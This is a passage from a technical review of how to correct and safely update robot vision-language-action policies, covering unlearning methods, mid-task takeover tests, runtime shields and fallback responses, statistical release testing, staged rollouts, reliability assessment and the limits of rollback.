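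Reinforcement learning may avoid much of the problem. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on one simulated task after another, using small adapters and rewards for success instead of demonstrations. Without replay, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 1 percentage point or less on each of three LIBERO suites, over three training runs. Success on tasks not used in training rose by 3 to 6 points. Forgetting increased significantly when the researchers removed any of the large pretrained model, the adapters or learning from the policy's own attempts. The method is promising for corrections, but it requires the robot to practise, which is slow on real hardware and can be dangerous if the fault is unsafe.

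The practical lesson for a team that corrects its robots by demonstration is to keep a few examples of every job the robot does and include them in each update. The PACER results are consistent with this. A retain set serves the same purpose in a weight edit, and the gap between gradient ascent and Gradient-Difference shows how much it can matter.

### An experiment that would settle the question

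No study has yet compared the leading methods on a real robot with many different skills. A decisive experiment would start with a policy that can do about 20 tasks, including several that share movements, such as opening two drawers, and several that share very little. It would also include an unsafe version of a useful skill, such as handing over a knife blade first. The researchers would remove the unsafe behaviour with each of these methods:

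- task-vector subtraction
- Gradient-Difference, VLA-Forget, SOUL and MoRE
- fine-tuning on good demonstrations alone
- full retraining without the unsafe demonstrations

The experimenters would choose the strength of each edit on one set of starting positions and test it on another. As Wang and colleagues advise, they would set limits in advance for the removed behaviour, the average retention and the worst-hit skill, and publish the result for every task. Twenty trials per task would reveal a collapse but could easily miss a fall in success rate from 95 to 80 percent, so the experiment would need considerably more.

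The researchers would then fine-tune each edited policy on an unrelated task and check whether the unsafe behaviour returned. They would also measure how quickly each policy relearned it compared with the fully retrained policy.

If one of the edits matched full retraining on every task, including those that share movements with the removed behaviour, the critics would be wrong about that method. If losses grew with the amount of shared movement for every method, engineers would have reason to use weight edits only for isolated skills, and retraining or an outside layer for everything else. If the edited policies relearned the unsafe behaviour much faster than the retrained one, the edits would only have masked it, even if they left other behaviours intact.

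## What does the robot do when a behaviour is blocked mid-task?

A robot that is blocked partway through a task may be moving or holding an object, and it still needs a next command. A block can occur when a run-time filter rejects an action or when a person forbids a task that has already begun. Most tests of weight edits miss this situation because they start with the arm in its usual position and record whether the robot completes the forbidden task. Some tests of filters count only violations. Two studies from 2026 show that a robot can score well on either measure and still drop what it is carrying, or do no work at all.

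### Taking over partway through

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what corrected policies do when a forbidden task is already under way. The idea came from language models, which may refuse a harmful request but continue a harmful answer if someone supplies the opening words.

In each simulated trial, the original OpenVLA-OFT starts the task. A corrected policy then takes over, either ten control steps after the gripper first closes or halfway between that point and the end of the task. All the methods take over from the same recorded states. The researchers prohibited 11 LIBERO tasks, one at a time, and ran up to 40 takeovers per task at each of the two points. Besides completion, they recorded two other outcomes:

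- **Physical incidents:** usually the held object falls more than 10 cm and touches neither the gripper nor its goal. The fall of another object also counts.
- **Saturated commands:** the policy's commands reach the controller's limits in at least 5 percent of steps, so it is driving the arm as hard as the controller allows.

The table shows percentages averaged over three LIBERO suites. RMU scrambles the policy's internal signals on the forbidden task, refusal training teaches the arm to return to its home position, and SAFI is the researchers' own method.

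| Method | Forbidden task completed from the start | Completed after takeover | Physical incidents after takeover | Saturated commands after takeover | Success at other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 98.1 | 99.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient-Difference | 0.0 | 11.7 | 27.5 | 99.4 | 40.4 |
| NPO with a retain set | 1.5 | 31.9 | 19.9 | 46.9 | 95.9 |
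| RMU | 39.9 | 50.6 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| Refusal training | 0.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 87.8 |
| VLA-Forget, adapted | 0.4 | 30.9 | 20.3 | 53.6 | 72.9 |
| SAFI | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.6 |

Almost every method except RMU would have passed a test from the starting position. But after a mid-task takeover, the adapted VLA-Forget completed nearly a third of the forbidden tasks. This result may not apply to the original VLA-Forget, because Liu and colleagues had to rebuild it for a policy without action tokens, and their version's outputs changed when they saved and reloaded it.

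Refusal training had both problems. The robot never turned on the forbidden stove when it began the task from the start, but it did so in 97.5 percent of early takeovers and in every later one. This is probably because the training examples for that task all stopped before the gripper touched the stove. When the task was to put a wine bottle on a rack, the robot never finished after a midway takeover, but 65 percent of those trials had a physical incident.

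Refusal training had looked very effective in an earlier test on a real Franka arm. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) paired harmless tasks with dangerous ones that need the same movements, such as inserting something into an ordinary slot or a power socket. A version of pi-0 trained only on harmless tasks completed the dangerous ones in 39.6 percent of trials. Adding examples of refusal reduced this to 0.4 percent, with 100 trials per condition. These trials did not include takeovers.

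Chen and colleagues also found that robots often fail to finish dangerous tasks because they are clumsy. They recorded when the robot reached a "commit" point, just before the harm becomes hard to avoid. In the simulated power-socket task, a policy called NORA finished 34 percent of trials and another called VLA-Adapter finished 36 percent. But NORA reached the commit point in 62 percent of trials, compared with 46 percent for VLA-Adapter.

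Withdrawing the instruction is unlikely to stop the robot. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six policies an empty instruction in 200 simulated trials each. All six started moving in every trial, and five completed some task in 30.5 to 94.0 percent of trials. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them.

### Training the robot to hold

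State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI) trains the policy to hold the arm still instead of performing the forbidden task. Liu and colleagues take demonstrations of that task, keep the images and instructions, and replace the actions. Every action in the new chunk holds the arm in place and repeats the first gripper command of the original chunk. If the gripper was closed around a bottle, the policy is trained to keep it closed.

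"Stay where it is" needs some care, because the policy outputs scaled numbers. The value for no movement along one axis is

h = 2(0 − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

where q₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of movement in the training data. If these are −2 and 6 millimetres, h is 2 · 2 / 8 − 1 = −0.5. A target of 0 would move the arm 2 millimetres forward at every step.

Training then minimises

L_fallback + L_retain

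L_fallback is the average absolute difference between the policy's output and the holding targets on the forbidden task. L_retain is the average absolute difference between the policy's output and the original actions on the permitted tasks. Both losses have a definite target, so training doesn't push the commands towards their limits as gradient ascent does. A typical edit took about 12 minutes on a data-centre GPU and did not noticeably slow the policy.

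The researchers removed each loss in turn on the Spatial and Object suites and found that each was necessary. Without L_fallback, the robot completed the forbidden task in at least 99.7 percent of takeovers. When they removed L_retain, the robot almost never completed the forbidden task, but it also failed every permitted task.

The most informative comparison varied which moments of the demonstrations received holding targets. When the targets came only from before the gripper first closed, the robot did not complete the forbidden task from the start, but it completed the task in 100 percent of mid-task takeovers on Spatial and 98.7 percent on Object. Spreading the same number of targets over the whole demonstration reduced both figures to 0.6 percent. The policy therefore needs examples of stopping mid-task, and more examples from the beginning of the task will not replace them.

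SAFI also worked against a planted fault that resembles a spurious behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to move a certain box to one part of the table whenever the box appeared. After SAFI, the robot never did this in the takeover tests, and its success rate on ordinary tasks was 96 percent, compared with 91 percent before the edit. NPO also blocked the planted behaviour every time, but physical incidents occurred in 22.5 percent of its takeovers.

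These results apply only where holding is acceptable. Before training, the researchers ran a scripted hold from the takeover states and excluded tasks where the hold failed to prevent completion or caused an incident. They tested one family of policies, in simulation, with one training seed, and results can vary between training runs. Jang and colleagues used similar holding targets to teach a policy to stay still when it had no real instruction. The arm touched nothing after any of their three training runs, but it stayed reliably in place after only one.

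### A shield that blocked nearly everything

In the other study, Qin and colleagues built a shield that removed at least 98 percent of violations on five simulated single-arm tasks, but the robot completed none of the tasks. The shield checked every action against limits on speed and position. In a stress test, the researchers injected unsafe commands and ran 50 trials per task with and without the shield. On the five tasks, the shield replaced 98 to 100 percent of actions with zeros, so the arm barely moved.

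The lack of completed tasks alone doesn't prove that the shield was to blame, because the five tasks also had a success rate of zero without it, and four of them used untrained policies. Only a sixth task, which needed two arms, ever succeeded without the shield, and its success rate fell from 2 percent to zero with it. The share of discarded actions is much stronger evidence, and a test that counted only violations would not have included it.

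Two separate defects were involved:

- **A forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace.** Engineers had set a square zone extending 5 cm either side of the origin, and the software added a margin of 8 cm. The result was a square 26 cm wide in an area the arm had to cross. Whenever the gripper entered it, the shield discarded the whole action, even one that would have moved the gripper out.
- **A position stuck at the origin.** In the ordinary evaluation code, the shield looked for the gripper's position under a name that the simulator interface never used. The code then substituted (0, 0, 0), which lay inside the forbidden zone, so the shield blocked every action wherever the arm was.

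The stress test used the correct positions and still paralysed the arm, which shows that the badly placed zone alone was enough to paralyse it. On the two-arm task, the shield also monitored only one arm, and 3,973 of 6,099 violations remained.

Two simple checks would have caught the defects: running a known good movement through the shield to confirm that the shield allowed it, and comparing the position the shield received with the one the simulator reported. Qin and colleagues recommend testing a shield on good movements before testing it on attacks, because a shield that blocks everything passes any test made only of attacks.

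### Hold, retreat or make a small correction

Even a correctly configured filter needs a suitable response when it blocks a command. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, compared four responses while keeping the filter's rule the same. In their simulation, OpenVLA carries a metal can past a charged battery, and the can could cause a short circuit if it comes near both terminals at once. They counted a hazard when it came within 20 millimetres of both. Each row gives percentages for 192 matched trials:

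| Response to a blocked command | Task success | Trials with a hazard | Commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8 | 26.9 | – |
| Hold position | 14.6 | 3.6 | 20.6 |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition | 46.9 | 14.1 | 1.7 |
| First safe option from a list, closest to the command first | 50.0 | 21.9 | 3.5 |

Holding the arm still reduced successes by about two-thirds and was no safer than retreating. The high share of blocked commands suggests that the policy kept repeating forbidden movements. If the arm doesn't move, the policy receives almost the same image and is likely to propose the same movement again. Retreating changes the situation, so the policy may take another route.

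The two small corrections kept success high but left much more of the hazard in place. They let the can travel along the edge of the forbidden region, where a small error is enough to push it inside. The barrier filters described earlier have the same drawback.

Retreat depends on accurate measurements. When Cao and colleagues introduced errors of typically 10 millimetres in the can's estimated size, hazards under one version of the rule rose from 1.6 to 12.0 percent. The arm also needs free space to move into. In the robot system *CarryOn* (2026), the arm moves away from the nearest obstacle and slightly upwards, then checks again whether it can continue. This would work well beside a shelf, but the upward movement could be dangerous if the arm were underneath it.

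### When neither holding nor stopping is safe

For some tasks, holding still and cutting the power are both dangerous:

- **A hot pan.** If an arm stops with a pan of oil over a lit burner, the oil keeps heating. If the gripper opens, the oil spills. The arm has to move the pan to a heatproof surface and set it down level, so engineers must make sure there is always such a surface within reach.
- **A load above a person.** Holding leaves the person under the load and dependent on the grip. Lowering the load could crush them. The arm should first move it sideways along a clear path, while an alarm tells the person to leave.
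- **A handover.** If the person has already taken hold of a knife, a robot that keeps its grip may cause them to pull and cut themselves. If they haven't, letting go drops the knife. The right response depends on who is supporting it, which the robot may have to infer from the force on its gripper.

With some grippers, a robot cannot keep holding an object after the power or air supply fails, even if its policy was trained to hold. *Loosing payload*, a post on the forum of the robot maker Universal Robots, warns that a vacuum gripper can lose its load less than a second after the power fails, and almost immediately if the air supply fails. The post also quotes the company's manual, which tells integrators to build tools so that a power cut does not create a hazard such as a falling workpiece.

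The revised ISO 10218 addresses part of this problem. According to IBF Solutions, it requires a safety function for a normal stop, such as at the end of a shift, which should not release the load unintentionally. The standard's second part also covers power loss and position holding, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. But if the robot stops and keeps hold of the pan, the pan is still over the burner. *Physical AI* therefore recommends a hazard analysis for each system and fallback responses that do not rely on the failed component.

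Engineers often arrange these responses in an escalating sequence. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes four steps for when no safe action is available: brake, reverse to the last state that had a safe action, search for a new plan, and call a person. This order assumes that engineers have verified that braking is safe in every state the robot may reach. That assumption is false for the hot pan, and a person called at the fourth step may arrive too late.

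The robot can also choose the least drastic response that is still viable. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) applies this approach to a humanoid performing acrobatics, which cannot freeze in mid-air. The software produces two scores, one estimating whether the planned movement is still viable and the other whether an upright recovery is. In the experiments, the robot continues if the movement score is above 0.2. Otherwise, it tries to recover if the recovery score is above 0.87, and falls in a way that limits damage if it is not. For example, with a movement score of 0.1 and a recovery score of 0.9, the robot tries to recover, but if the recovery score then drops to 0.8, it switches to the protective fall.

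Under a similar rule, a robot carrying the pan might finish the delivery rather than stop, if the destination is safe. It could then complete a task that someone has just forbidden. Engineers therefore have to decide, for each stage of a task, whether the prohibition applies to the result, as with handing someone a knife blade-first, or only to starting the task again.

### What an acceptance test must record

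An acceptance test for a correction has to start some trials partway through the forbidden behaviour. The starting points should include the moment after the robot picks something up and the last moment at which it can still avoid harm. For a handover, they should include the person touching the object and the person taking its full weight. The test should then record all of the following for each trial:

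- whether the robot completed the forbidden behaviour or reached a commit point
- what happened to the held object, nearby objects and any person, including drops, contact forces and commands at the controller's limits
- which fallback ran, how many commands the filter blocked, and whether the filter received the robot's true position
- where the robot and the object ended up, and whether they could safely stay there

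Engineers need to combine these results trial by trial, because separate averages can hide how few trials went well. On the Spatial suite, Gradient-Difference left the forbidden task unfinished in 98.6 percent of takeovers. But only 72.1 percent avoided both completing the task and causing a physical incident, and commands saturated in 99.3 percent, so at most 0.7 percent were acceptable on all three measures. With SAFI, 96.6 percent of takeovers were acceptable on all three.

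Recording must also continue long enough for a slow failure to appear. When Liu and colleagues doubled the observation period for midway takeovers on the Spatial suite from 220 to 440 control steps, SAFI's average completion rate rose from 6.9 to 9.4 percent. All the completions came from one task, in which the bowl started between a plate and a small dish. In that task, completions rose from 27.5 to 37.5 percent, and the share of trials that ended with the gripper still touching the bowl fell from 72.5 to 32.5 percent, so the shorter test had overstated how stable the hold was.

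The same test should measure permitted tasks with the correction on and off, using a policy that can do them. Otherwise a shield that stops all movement could pass, as could one tested on a policy that never succeeds. The original policy is also a useful reference for incidents. On the Object suite, it had a recorded incident in 30.6 percent of takeovers, but all of these incidents occurred in successful trials that ended with the item touching the basket, so some may just be the normal way of dropping an item into a basket.

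Simulation can cover many takeover points with little effort, but slipping grips, hot oil and a person's reactions need physical tests. Engineers can use harmless substitutes, such as cold water instead of hot oil and a blunt plastic knife instead of a real one. When Chen and colleagues ran trials on a real arm, they used a soft mannequin in place of an infant and kept an operator within reach of an emergency stop.

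## How much testing shows that an update is safe to release?

Release engineers rely on staged tests. Simulation, a laboratory robot and a canary release each catch some bad updates, and a rollback limits the damage from those that get through. Assurance specialists, who judge whether the evidence for a system's safety is strong enough, argue that no practical amount of testing can show that a harm is rare. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that a system can be worse than required and still pass every test its developers can feasibly run.

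The two groups mostly worry about different faults. A drop in success rate from 40 to 20 percent is hard to miss in a hundred trials, but an injury that happens once in 10,000 hours may not occur during months of testing.

### Comparing success rates

Suppose the incumbent succeeds at a task 40 percent of the time, and engineers reject any candidate that scores more than 10 points lower. In a ten-trial test, like the one Zhang and colleagues used on a real arm, they would reject a candidate with two or fewer successes. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent scores that badly with probability

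0.6¹⁰ + 10 · 0.4 · 0.6⁹ + 45 · 0.4² · 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.17

The rule therefore discards 17 percent of the candidates that are as good as the incumbent. If a candidate's true success rate has fallen to 20 percent, the same calculation gives a 68 percent chance of rejection, so 32 percent of these much worse candidates pass. Longer tests reduce both errors:

| Trials | Successes needed to pass | Equally good candidates rejected (%) | Candidates at 20 percent success that pass (%) |
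|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 17 | 32 |
| 25 | 8 | 15 | 11 |
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 1 |

Checking every job separately makes false rejections more common. If a robot has ten jobs, each with a 40 percent success rate, and engineers apply the ten-trial rule to each, an unchanged policy has an 84 percent chance of failing at least one check. Averaging results across jobs avoids this but can hide the loss of a single skill.

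Small differences need far more trials. To compare success rates p and q, engineers need roughly this many trials of each version:

n ≈ 7.85 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Distinguishing success rates of 80 and 85 percent takes n = 7.85 · (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 trials of each version. The factor 7.85 gives a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference between equal policies and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. At three minutes per trial, testing both versions would take 90 hours. With 50 trials of each, engineers could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 points.

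### Stopping a test early

When one policy is clearly better, a long test wastes time. But checking for a significant difference after every few trials, and stopping once one appears, raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5 percent level, that chance is about 14 percent.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with a sequential test called STEP. Engineers first choose the maximum number of trials and the total chance of a false result they will accept. If they choose 100 trials per policy and a 5 percent chance of a false result, STEP allows this risk to grow by up to 0.05 percentage points with each pair of trials. The risk is therefore at most 1 percent by the 20th pair.

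Before the test, the software considers many possible success rates that two equally good policies could share, and calculates how likely the policies are to reach each combination of successes. It then marks as many combinations as possible as stopping points while keeping the risk of declaring a winner between equal policies within the permitted limit. During the test, engineers declare a winner if the current combination is a stopping point, and otherwise run another pair of trials.

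On real robots, the number of trials depended strongly on the difference between the policies:

| Comparison | Success rates observed (%) | Trials per policy before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, before and after more training | 56 and 92 | 19–23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28 and 80 | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68 and 76 | No decision after 100 |

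The ranges come from varying the maximum number of trials from 50 to 500. Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling the carrot comparison would require a limit of about 500 trials per policy, close to the formula's 490.

STEP can also compare policies on several tasks. In simulation, the researchers allowed a 1 percent chance of a false result on each of three tasks, so the chance of any false result was at most 3 percent. The test needed 36, 131 and 225 trials per policy on the three tasks, compared with 500 per task in the full data set.

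A safe release rule requires evidence that the candidate is at most a stated margin worse than the incumbent. Releasing whenever tests find no regression is less safe, because an inconclusive test does not show that two policies are equally good, and engineers could make release easier by testing less. STEP assumes independent trials under unchanging conditions, so a gripper that wears out during the comparison can invalidate the result.

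### A gate tested with planted regressions

Qin and colleagues, whose shield had stopped their robot from moving, also tested two ways of handling bad updates. They trained control modules for a simulated two-armed robot that inserts a peg into a hole, in four runs of 13 rounds each. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 of each run, they replaced the new version with one whose weights they had corrupted with random noise, making 12 planted regressions in all.

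The gate ran the candidate and the incumbent for 30 fresh trials each. It accepted the candidate if its average reward, a score for progress on the task, was no more than 10 percent below the incumbent's. A second system, a dip detector, installed every version and restored the previous one if reward fell more than 15 percent below the median of the last three rounds. A third system also installed every version but relied on further training to recover.

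| System | Planted regressions caught | Average loss of reward when a regression was planted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Install everything | – | 14.5 |
| Gate | 12 of 12, before installation | None |
| Dip detector | 9 of 12, after installation | 17.6 |

The gate's perfect score is less impressive because the researchers chose enough noise to push the regressions well past the 10 percent limit, with measured losses of 16.0 to 36.4 percent. The gate also rejected 9 of the 40 candidates without added noise (22.5 percent), with four in one run, five in another and none in the other two. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a policy worse.

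The dip detector missed all three regressions in one run, where reward fell by 9.5, 6.0 and 13.4 percent, all within the 15 percent allowance. It missed none in the other runs. The detector never restored an old version without cause, but it could not prevent the initial loss because it acted only after the bad version was in use.

In a separate test that varied the amount of noise, the detector missed more versions as the regression got smaller. It caught 11 of 12 at the original noise level, 5 of 12 at a somewhat lower level, and none at 40 percent of the original level or less. The detector could also miss a gradual decline. If reward fell by 5 percent every round, each new version would be only about 10 percent below the median of the previous three.

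Qin and colleagues judged the versions by reward rather than harm. Each gate decision used 60 trials, which would take three hours on a real robot at three minutes per trial.

### Testing in simulators and world models

Engineers can run thousands of simulated trials. In a conventional simulator, they build the scene and a physics program calculates the motion. A world model instead learns to predict the result of each action. Both methods can mispredict what happens when an updated policy does something new.

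Results can differ greatly even between two simulators. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) fine-tuned Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, a 3-billion-parameter VLA, on LIBERO's Spatial suite. The model succeeded in 97.65 percent of trials in LIBERO's simulator but failed all 68 industrial scenarios in another simulator, Isaac Sim, missing the object each time.

Kim, whose company develops ROBOGATE, concludes that a good benchmark score does not predict readiness for industrial use. All seven VLAs that Kim tested in the new simulator scored zero, even with ordinary objects and lighting. This result supports caution, but it may partly reflect a poor connection between the models and the simulator. A scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios, which shows that the tasks were possible but not that the models received suitable images or that the software scaled their actions correctly. Kim also ran no trials on real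 robots, so the experiment cannot show which simulator better predicts a real robot's performance.

To measure that agreement, engineers need to run the same policies in matching simulated and real scenes. They can then correct the simulated result:

corrected rate = simulated rate + average difference between real and simulated results in the matched scenes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 percent of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 matched scenes, it succeeds 88 times in simulation and 78 times on the robot. Subtracting this 10-point gap from 90 percent gives a corrected success rate of 80 percent.

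The number of real trials this saves depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. If ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes in the matched scenes, the best weighting reduces the real trials needed by up to ρ², which is about half at a correlation of 0.7 but only 9 percent at 0.3. Engineers also need to recheck the correlation after a major update, because a simulator that predicted the old policy's outcomes well may miss the new one's mistakes.

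### Searching for failures

Engineers can search in simulation for conditions in which a policy fails. Kim's search began with 20,000 trials spread across different object weights, friction levels and other conditions, half on a Franka arm and half on a UR5e. A second round added 10,000 Franka trials under conditions where the success rate had been between 30 and 70 percent. The whole search took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

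From the Franka results, Kim derived a formula for the friction coefficient μ at which the robot succeeds half the time with an object of mass m kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The boundary is 0.43 for a 0.1-kilogram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram object, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier one. An engineer could use this boundary to keep heavy, slippery objects away from the robot or to choose conditions for real trials.

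The evidence that the second stage helped is weak. Kim used the data to train a model that predicts failures and measured how often it gave a failed trial a higher risk than a successful one. This rose from 75.4 to 78.0 percent with the extra trials, but Kim did not test the effect of adding 10,000 trials without the focused search, so the gain may have come from the additional data alone. All 30,000 trials used a scripted controller, so they do not show how well the method finds a learned policy's shortcuts.

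A search that concentrates on difficult conditions also overstates how often the robot will fail in normal use. Suppose the robot fails in 30 percent of trials with heavy, slippery objects, but these objects make up only 1 percent of its attempts in normal use. Failures with them then occur in 0.3 percent of all attempts. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a model of this kind for safety-related machine learning, in which each situation has its own failure probability, which engineers update as evidence accumulates.

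### How long a clean record must be

For rare harms, engineers usually have to reason from a record with no incidents. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3, so a clean record gives an upper limit of

λ ≈ 3 / n

at 95 percent confidence. To show that incidents happen less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need 30,000 hours without one. A single incident during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours.

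The size of the fleet determines how long this takes and how much harm a fault can do in the meantime. Suppose each robot runs 20 hours a day and the true rate is one incident per 10,000 hours:

| | 10 robots | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect 30,000 hours | 150 days | 1.5 days |
| Expected further incidents if engineers take a day to react | 0.02 | 2 |

A canary release therefore greatly limits the harm from a slow reaction, but evidence also accumulates more slowly. In two weeks, ten robots would run for a combined 2,800 hours and have only a 24 percent chance of revealing this fault. If no incident occurred, engineers could conclude only that the rate was probably below one incident per 930 hours.

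Canaries work much better for frequent faults. If a fault causes one incident per 100 robot-hours, a canary group of ten robots would have an 86 percent chance of revealing it on the first day. Releasing the update to all 1,000 robots at once would cause about 200 incidents that day.

The calculation also assumes that the hours are representative. A thousand robots that pack the same mugs under the same lights may repeat one easy situation many times, and a day and a half is too short for dirt to build up or grippers to wear. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor doubts whether tests are independent, passing more tests can eventually reduce justified confidence in the system. This does not happen if the assessor has reason to believe that the system may have no faults.

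Other industries have the same problem with much stricter targets. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it is as safe as the average US driver. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if assessors are already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. In civil aviation, the limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Western regulators check that software developers followed approved practices, rather than demanding statistical proof that the software meets this limit.

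IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Raising exposure gradually

Bishop and colleagues propose that assessors estimate how much longer a system can operate with an acceptable chance of no incident, rather than prove that it will be safe for its whole life. Each period without an incident then justifies another limited period of operation.

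The method starts with the assessor's confidence that the system has no fault that could cause an incident. Suppose this is 92 percent, and the robots have run for 3,000 hours without an incident. If there is a fault, it would probably have caused an incident already if it occurred very often, and it is unlikely to cause one soon if it occurs very rarely. The worst case is a fault between these extremes, which had about a 70 percent chance of causing no incident in the 3,000 hours.

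After the clean period, the probability of such a fault falls from 8 percent to

0.08 · 0.7 / (0.92 + 0.08 · 0.7) ≈ 5.7 percent

Over the next 15,000 hours, five times as long, the fault would stay hidden with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. The chance of an incident is therefore at most 5.7 percent · 0.83, or about 4.8 percent. Any other failure rate gives a lower figure, so the assessor does not have to guess the true rate.

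The result depends heavily on the initial confidence. Bishop and colleagues' figures give these limits for a 95 percent chance of no incident after 3,000 clean hours:

| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault (%) | Further operation allowed | Time for 100 robots at 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 15,000 hours | 7.5 days |
| 82 | 3,000 hours | 1.5 days |
| 50 | 600 hours | 7 hours |
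| 7 | 120 hours | 1.4 hours |

With 92 percent confidence, a vendor could run 10 robots for 15 days and then 100 robots for 7.5 days. If there were still no incidents, the fleet would have logged 18,000 hours, enough to justify another 90,000, or 4.5 days with 1,000 robots. This is much faster than running 10 robots for 150 days, but each step can carry a risk of up to 5 percent, and the vendor would not have shown that the long-term rate is below one incident per 10,000 hours.

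Expanding a fleet suddenly uses up the justified operating time quickly. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five industrial vehicles run safely for two years, which justifies another 600 vehicle-months of operation, enough for the original five to run for ten more years. If ten more vehicles enter service every month, the 600 vehicle-months last only 10 months. If three are added each month for the first year and ten each month after that, they last 15.4 months.

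Engineers would find it hard to justify 92 percent confidence for a learned manipulation policy, especially one they have just repaired. Bishop and colleagues intend the simplest version of their method for systems simple enough that they may have no dangerous faults. A basic protective stop fits that description better than a VLA does. For early operation, Bishop and colleagues let engineers claim a small upper limit on the failure rate instead of claiming no faults, as long as the expected number of incidents stays far below the accepted risk. Engineers would still have to justify that limit with evidence from before the release.

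*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this work by deriving worst-case probabilities that software will operate without failure in the future.

### Carrying confidence over to a new version

Incident-free hours are direct evidence only about the policy version that was running. If a vendor with ten robots updates the policy every month, no version accumulates more than about 6,000 hours. Even with no incidents, that supports only an upper limit of one incident per 2,000 hours. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to count the old version's record as evidence for the new one.

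*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies when this is justified. It assumes an assessor who has some confidence that the old version's failure rate is below a stated limit, and some confidence that the new version is no worse. The method uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with these two statements gives the highest expected failure rate.

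Suppose the assessor is 99 percent confident that the old version fails in no more than 1 of 1,000 attempts, and 90 percent confident that the new version is at least as reliable. Before anyone tests the new version, its worst-case expected failure rate is 11 percent, because the assessor has said nothing about how bad it could be if it is worse. Clean trials reduce this quickly at first. The table gives expected failures per 10,000 attempts:

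| Clean trials of the new version | No claim that the old version is fault-free | 50 percent confidence that the old version is fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

Without the claim in the last column, the result never falls below 10 per 10,000, the limit for the old version, no matter how many clean trials the new version completes. The claim helps because it implies that both versions may be fault-free. If the assessor is 50 percent confident that the old version has no faults and 90 percent confident that the new one is no worse, there is at least a 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 40 percent chance that both are fault-free.

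Littlewood and colleagues also warn against starting with the old version's reliability estimate and updating it with the new version's test results. This can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly better. Suppose the old version either never fails or fails half the time, with equal probability. Ten trials without a failure would almost rule out the second possibility, leaving an expected failure rate of 0.05 percent.

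A repair that makes a fault less frequent also makes it easier for a short test to miss. Suppose that, after the repair, a faulty new version fails only 5 percent of the time. It would pass all ten trials 60 percent of the time, so a clean result leaves a 37 percent chance that the new version is faulty and an expected failure rate of 1.9 percent.

Engineers need separate evidence that a new version of a learned policy is no worse than the old one, because even a targeted weight edit can damage other skills. They could defend that claim more easily for a lower speed limit than for new weights, but the slower arm would still need testing on tasks where delay is dangerous.

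Later research, summarised in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), applies similar methods to self-driving cars. It finds that safe operation before a change can strengthen claims about the new version when there is little data from after the change. But this benefit depends on prior confidence that the software is free of faults, which a vendor cannot get just by counting the hours the old version ran safely.

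## What can a rollback restore in a physical system?

Staged release depends on the ability to return to the previous policy when an update goes wrong. This is close to an undo on a website, but on a robot it restores only files, and any spill, injury or rearranged shelf remains.

A rollback can still limit further harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 robots with a fault that causes one incident per 10,000 robot-hours, engineers who take a day to react can expect two more incidents. If they restore the old version within an hour, they can expect 0.1. This assumes that the old version still works as well as before and that engineers can install it safely.

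### What does not come back

Suppose a robot adds 5 millilitres of reagent to a vial, and the software crashes before recording it. A restored policy that relies on the record will add the reagent again. *Physical AI* therefore recommends storing a checkpoint outside the policy after each verified step, with the sample's identity and the measured quantity. After a restart, the software compares the checkpoint with current sensor readings, because someone may have moved the vial or the sample may be too old to use. Software cannot remove the wrong reagent once it is mixed in, so the robot has to check any irreversible step before carrying it out.

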